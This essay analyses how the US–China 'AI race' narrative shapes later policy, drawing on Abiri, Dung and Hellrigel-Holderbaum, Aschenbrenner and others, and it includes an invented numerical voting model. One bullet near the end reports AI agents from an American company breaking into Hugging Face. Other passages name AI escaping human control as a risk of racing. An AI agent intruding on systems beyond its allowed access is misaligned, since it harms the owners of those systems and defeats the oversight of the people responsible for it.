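Voters have had little influence over officials on AI, so an official who accepts the race claim can keep acting on it for years. The claim could then affect decisions well beyond the one a company first used it to influence. Official documents may start to treat the race as a premise. People who want a safety rule may have to prove more than before, and officials may have to meet a standard they endorsed. A rival country may also take the policy as evidence of a race and speed up. The wording of official documents is on record, but most of the other effects are supported only by argument.

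### A premise in official documents

By the end of 2025, the race was a stated premise of White House documents, including the AI Action Plan and Trump's December order against state AI laws. Companies had also adopted the administration's wording. Abiri records that Google, in its comments on the plan, quoted and welcomed the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance."

The race premise predates Trump's second term. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026), the journalist Yi-Ling Liu dates American fear of losing the race to 2017, when China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a federal commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not ready and recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls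 the next year. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at nearly all mental work.

In Scott and Lyman's terms, a claim that reaches this stage is no longer an account that listeners judge, but one of the background expectations they use to judge other accounts. A civil servant who carries out the December order doesn't need to ask whether the race exists. The documents contain the premise, but we can't tell from them whether any particular official would have decided differently without it.

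### Who has to prove what

Abiri calls the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice" and saw it at its height in the proposed moratorium on state laws. The doctrine's adherents would put off rules until nobody can catch their country, or, as he puts it, "win first, tidy up later". He argues that governments that think this way are reluctant to bind their own companies unless rivals accept comparable limits.

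If he is right, the doctrine has shifted the burden of proof. A company that objects to a rule would ordinarily have to show the rule's drawbacks, but now whoever proposes it must show that it would not slow AI development or that China would adopt it too.

The best evidence that an accepted race claim shapes later policy is how supporters of regulation talk. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, launched his AI framework in 2023 by saying that "innovation must be our north star". Maria Cantwell defended the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws as a step toward American leadership. Abiri also takes on the burden of answering the race claim. He sets aside whether the race metaphor is apt and disputes the three assumptions he thinks the race doctrine rests on. He argues that leads don't last, noting that the price of running a model of a given ability fell about 280-fold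 in the two years to October 2024. He argues that rules slow development only a little, citing a review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. He also disputes that speed brings security. Borrowing three time horizons from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, he expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then biological weapons, then loss of control.

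His evidence on the cost of rules is the weakest because much of it concerns environmental rules, and filtering a factory's smoke is not much like delaying an AI model.

Abiri doesn't compare bills or hearings from before and after officials adopted the doctrine, so this step remains an argument. American events since then fit it only in part. Supporters of blocking state laws had to offer more federal duties with each new proposal, so they bore at least as much of the burden of proof as their opponents.

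### Officials and the standard they endorsed

When an official says that everything depends on winning the AI race, critics can judge his later policies by that claim. Scholars of the race have written little about this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) come closest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they remark that repeated loosening of chip controls, including the H200 sales, suggests the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

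Records show that members of Congress made the same point as a criticism when they backed limits on chip sales to China. It is harder to know whether Trump's talk of dominance strengthened their position, because many members distrusted China long before he began talking that way.

This form of feedback favors export controls and works against limits at home, so it need not lead to less regulation. When Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins", he made it harder to accept one later, since opponents could quote him. But Rendall and colleagues also quote him as saying that the United States is leading China and everyone else. A supporter of a slowdown could cite that remark, because a country that is ahead has some time to spare.

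### What a rival may conclude

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned early about the effect abroad. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the *narrative* of a race. The dangers they named included developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater likelihood of conflict. China had already announced its ambitions, and they wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy.

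Rendall and colleagues write that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. International relations scholars call the general pattern a *security dilemma*, in which one state's step to protect itself makes another feel less safe, the second responds in kind, and the first concludes that it was right to worry.

There is little direct evidence that American words have had this effect. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, though the participant was the kind of person who would know.

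Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher U.S. technology controls push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden-era chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both sources describe effects of the controls themselves, which China would have noticed whatever reasons Washington gave, so the race claim matters here only if it made the controls easier to adopt.

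Some Chinese ambition also predates recent American policy, so it can't have been a reply to it. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. Abiri presents this as China's own version of the sacrifice. But the regulators kept security assessments and strict control of content, and a government that wanted economic growth might have dropped the plan even without a rival.

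### Is there a race to lose?

The fourth step assumes that China is not yet racing at full speed, or could still be persuaded not to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cave's co-author in 2018, has since argued in the essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the usual American story is largely invented. In that story, China is racing the United States to *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability, in order to dominate the world permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that Chinese and American companies compete.

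Liu gives the evidence in her article. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not centralized the country's computing power, which Liu thinks a serious state project would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers that says it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

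She also recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

Chinese documents are limited evidence, because a government can pursue more than it publishes. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not *appear* to be racing, "at any rate in public". The test of centralized computing is also a little unfair, since the American push toward AGI has come from private companies and Washington has not pooled their computers either. If companies can race without a state plan, the evidence should include what Chinese companies are doing. Several of their chief executives say they want AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites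 a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective.

### The reply

Evidence from outside the AI companies also supports the claim that Chinese competition is real. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, credits China with more than 70 percent of the world's AI patent filings and the most AI research papers, though American papers lead among the most cited. It calls Huawei's Ascend 910C chip comparable to top American products. Patents measure activity better than quality, but Abiri's own figures also show China catching up. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Some of that narrowing may have occurred because the leading models had few points left to gain on the test. More recently, Späth (2026), in *The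 Great AI Game*, described a steady pattern of open models catching up with the pioneers within months.

Späth subtitled his paper "The Race That Isn't One", and Abiri wants more regulation, so neither offers these facts as an argument for racing. Readers could take them as a reason to hurry, but Abiri takes them as a reason to doubt that a lead is worth much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". Amadori and colleagues explain why people who hold this view expect a lead to last. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the best system improves fastest, so a gap that used to shrink starts to grow. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".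 If so, price declines and test scores from 2024 are weak evidence about that period. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, concedes that such a change is plausible at some point. Amodei's statement in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development gives this concession more weight.

Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that profits from chips, energy and data centers, and Transformer calls his race narrative "a lucrative investment thesis". The AI Now Institute likewise calls the arms-race narrative a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because it brings them government patronage. These interests don't show that the claim is wrong, but they give listeners a reason to check it. The evidence that China competes hard in AI is much stronger than the evidence that Beijing had launched an AGI project in 2017.

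Even Aschenbrenner made his claim conditional, writing that the picture could change "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilizes for AGI. So he and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree less about what China was doing in 2024 than about what it would do next and whether American policy can affect that.

### Why critics think racing loses

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept most of the racers' premises for the sake of argument. They define a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it the means to dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or will.

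People who reason this way see a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, show what one country gets in each case, and only their order matters.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model because it leaves out the dangers that racing creates for the country that races. A hurried developer may build AI that escapes control, a rival who fears domination may attack first, and whoever controls the system, including someone in the winning country, may misuse it. They also think the prize is less certain than the racers suppose. They concede that racing may be warranted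 against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and argue that deterrence and cooperation can influence what the opponent does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country races whatever it expects its rival to do, so talk about the race does no further harm. If racing is the better choice only against a rival who races, each country's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that publicly accepts the race claim changes its rival's expectations and can therefore affect whether the rival races. The feedback argument holds only if the critics are right about the payoffs as well as about China.

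*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also undermine the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a state that thinks it is losing has a strong reason to stop its rival from finishing.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are more cautious about that danger. Their triple risk is being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They doubt that a government would knowingly attack a nuclear power to stop something that may still look like science fiction. But they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there. They also worry that states in a hurry will hand military decisions to machines. On control, they argue that a race leaves less time for safety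 research and makes it harder for the two countries to collaborate on it, which they consider the most promising form of cooperation.

Others think speed could make the world safer. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the leader could use some of it for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, and Amodei said something similar about 2023. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes opposing views on whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If the uncertain period is more dangerous, that is a reason to get through it quickly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that acceleration could improve stability.

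### An invented example

A small calculation shows how a refusal today could make the next refusal more reasonable. Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for its own AI companies. The rule prevents a harm of size *H* unless a rival country goes ahead anyway, which happens with probability *q*. In that case the harm still comes, and the country also loses a lead worth *L*. The rule therefore pays if

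(1 − *q*)*H* > *qL*.

The left side is the harm the legislature can expect to avoid, and the right side is the lead it can expect to lose. Let *L* be 50 throughout.

| Decision | *H* | *q* | Harm avoided | Lead lost | Does the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 100 | 0.7 | 30 | 35 | No |
| Later vote, rival unaffected by the first | 130 | 0.7 | 39 | 35 | Yes |
| Later vote, after the first refusal raised *q* | 130 | 0.8 | 26 | 40 | No |

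By the later vote the technology has become more dangerous, and the rule would pass if nothing else had changed. But the rival took the first refusal as a sign that the country was racing, which raised *q*, the probability that the rival goes ahead, from 0.7 to 0.8. The harm must now exceed 200 for the rule to be worthwhile, up from about 117. The legislators therefore reject the rule again, though they weigh the figures correctly both times.

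If they made a mistake, it was treating *q* as a fact about the rival that their own vote could not change. If they had expected the rule to reassure the rival and lower *q* from 0.70 to 0.66, the first vote would have gone the other way, by 34 to 33.

The result also depends on the value of the lead, *L*. If Abiri is right that leads soon disappear, and *L* is only 20, the rule passes in all three cases. If Aschenbrenner is right, *L* could be so large that no plausible harm outweighs it.

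The model leaves out a good deal:

- A rule can prevent harm at home whatever a rival does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company, and better controls at OpenAI could have stopped them even if every Chinese laboratory had gone ahead.
- Racing may itself increase *H*, because hurried developers make more mistakes.
- A rule may slow companies very little, in which case the country loses less than *L*.
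- Nobody knows *q*. Legislators will often get their estimate from companies that gain if it is high.
- There may be better choices than passing the rule or refusing it, such as a rule that takes effect when the rival adopts one, or an agreement that each side can verify.

Above all, the rise from 0.7 to 0.8 is an assumption. A rival might ignore the refusal, or welcome it as permission to relax.

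### Feedback or a common cause

If a government accepts the race claim one year and refuses a safety rule the next, accepting the claim may have led to the refusal, or the same pressures may have produced both.

Lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation for light AI rules. Transformer lists industry ties among Trump's AI appointees other than David Sacks: Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, a military contractor. Officials with these backgrounds might have favored light rules even if China had no AI industry. Habit is another possible explanation. A talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Move Fast, Break Things* (2026) was about an earlier contest in which American states used tax breaks, subsidies and deregulation to attract technology companies from one another. Legislators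 used to that contest could respond to competition with China in the same way.

The change from Biden to Trump is a rough test of how much the race claim shapes policy, because the new officials kept the same premise. The Biden administration believed in the race and concluded that it should keep advanced chips from China. Trump officials instead set out to sell American technology as widely as possible, eventually including some of those chips to China. So the race claim does not determine policy by itself, and much depends on who holds office and which companies they listen to. The claim may still rule out some options, since neither administration was willing to impose strict rules on American developers without regard to China.

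Feedback would be easier to see where it works against the interests of those who promoted the claim. Nvidia said that its sales would help America win, and members of Congress then used winning as the reason to restrict those sales. Nvidia's lobbying cannot explain that, but other companies, including Anthropic, had long wanted tighter chip controls, so lobbying could still be part of the explanation.

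To show that a particular American policy affected China, one would want Chinese decisions that followed the policy and cited it, especially decisions that dropped a safety measure or moved money toward AGI. Earlier plans, such as those of 2017 and 2018, would have to serve as the baseline. Beijing's deliberations are closed, as Abiri notes, and scholars have to infer its reasons from speeches and successive versions of rules. Those speeches can mislead in either direction, because a Chinese official who wants money for AI has the same reason as an American company to say that the other side is racing.
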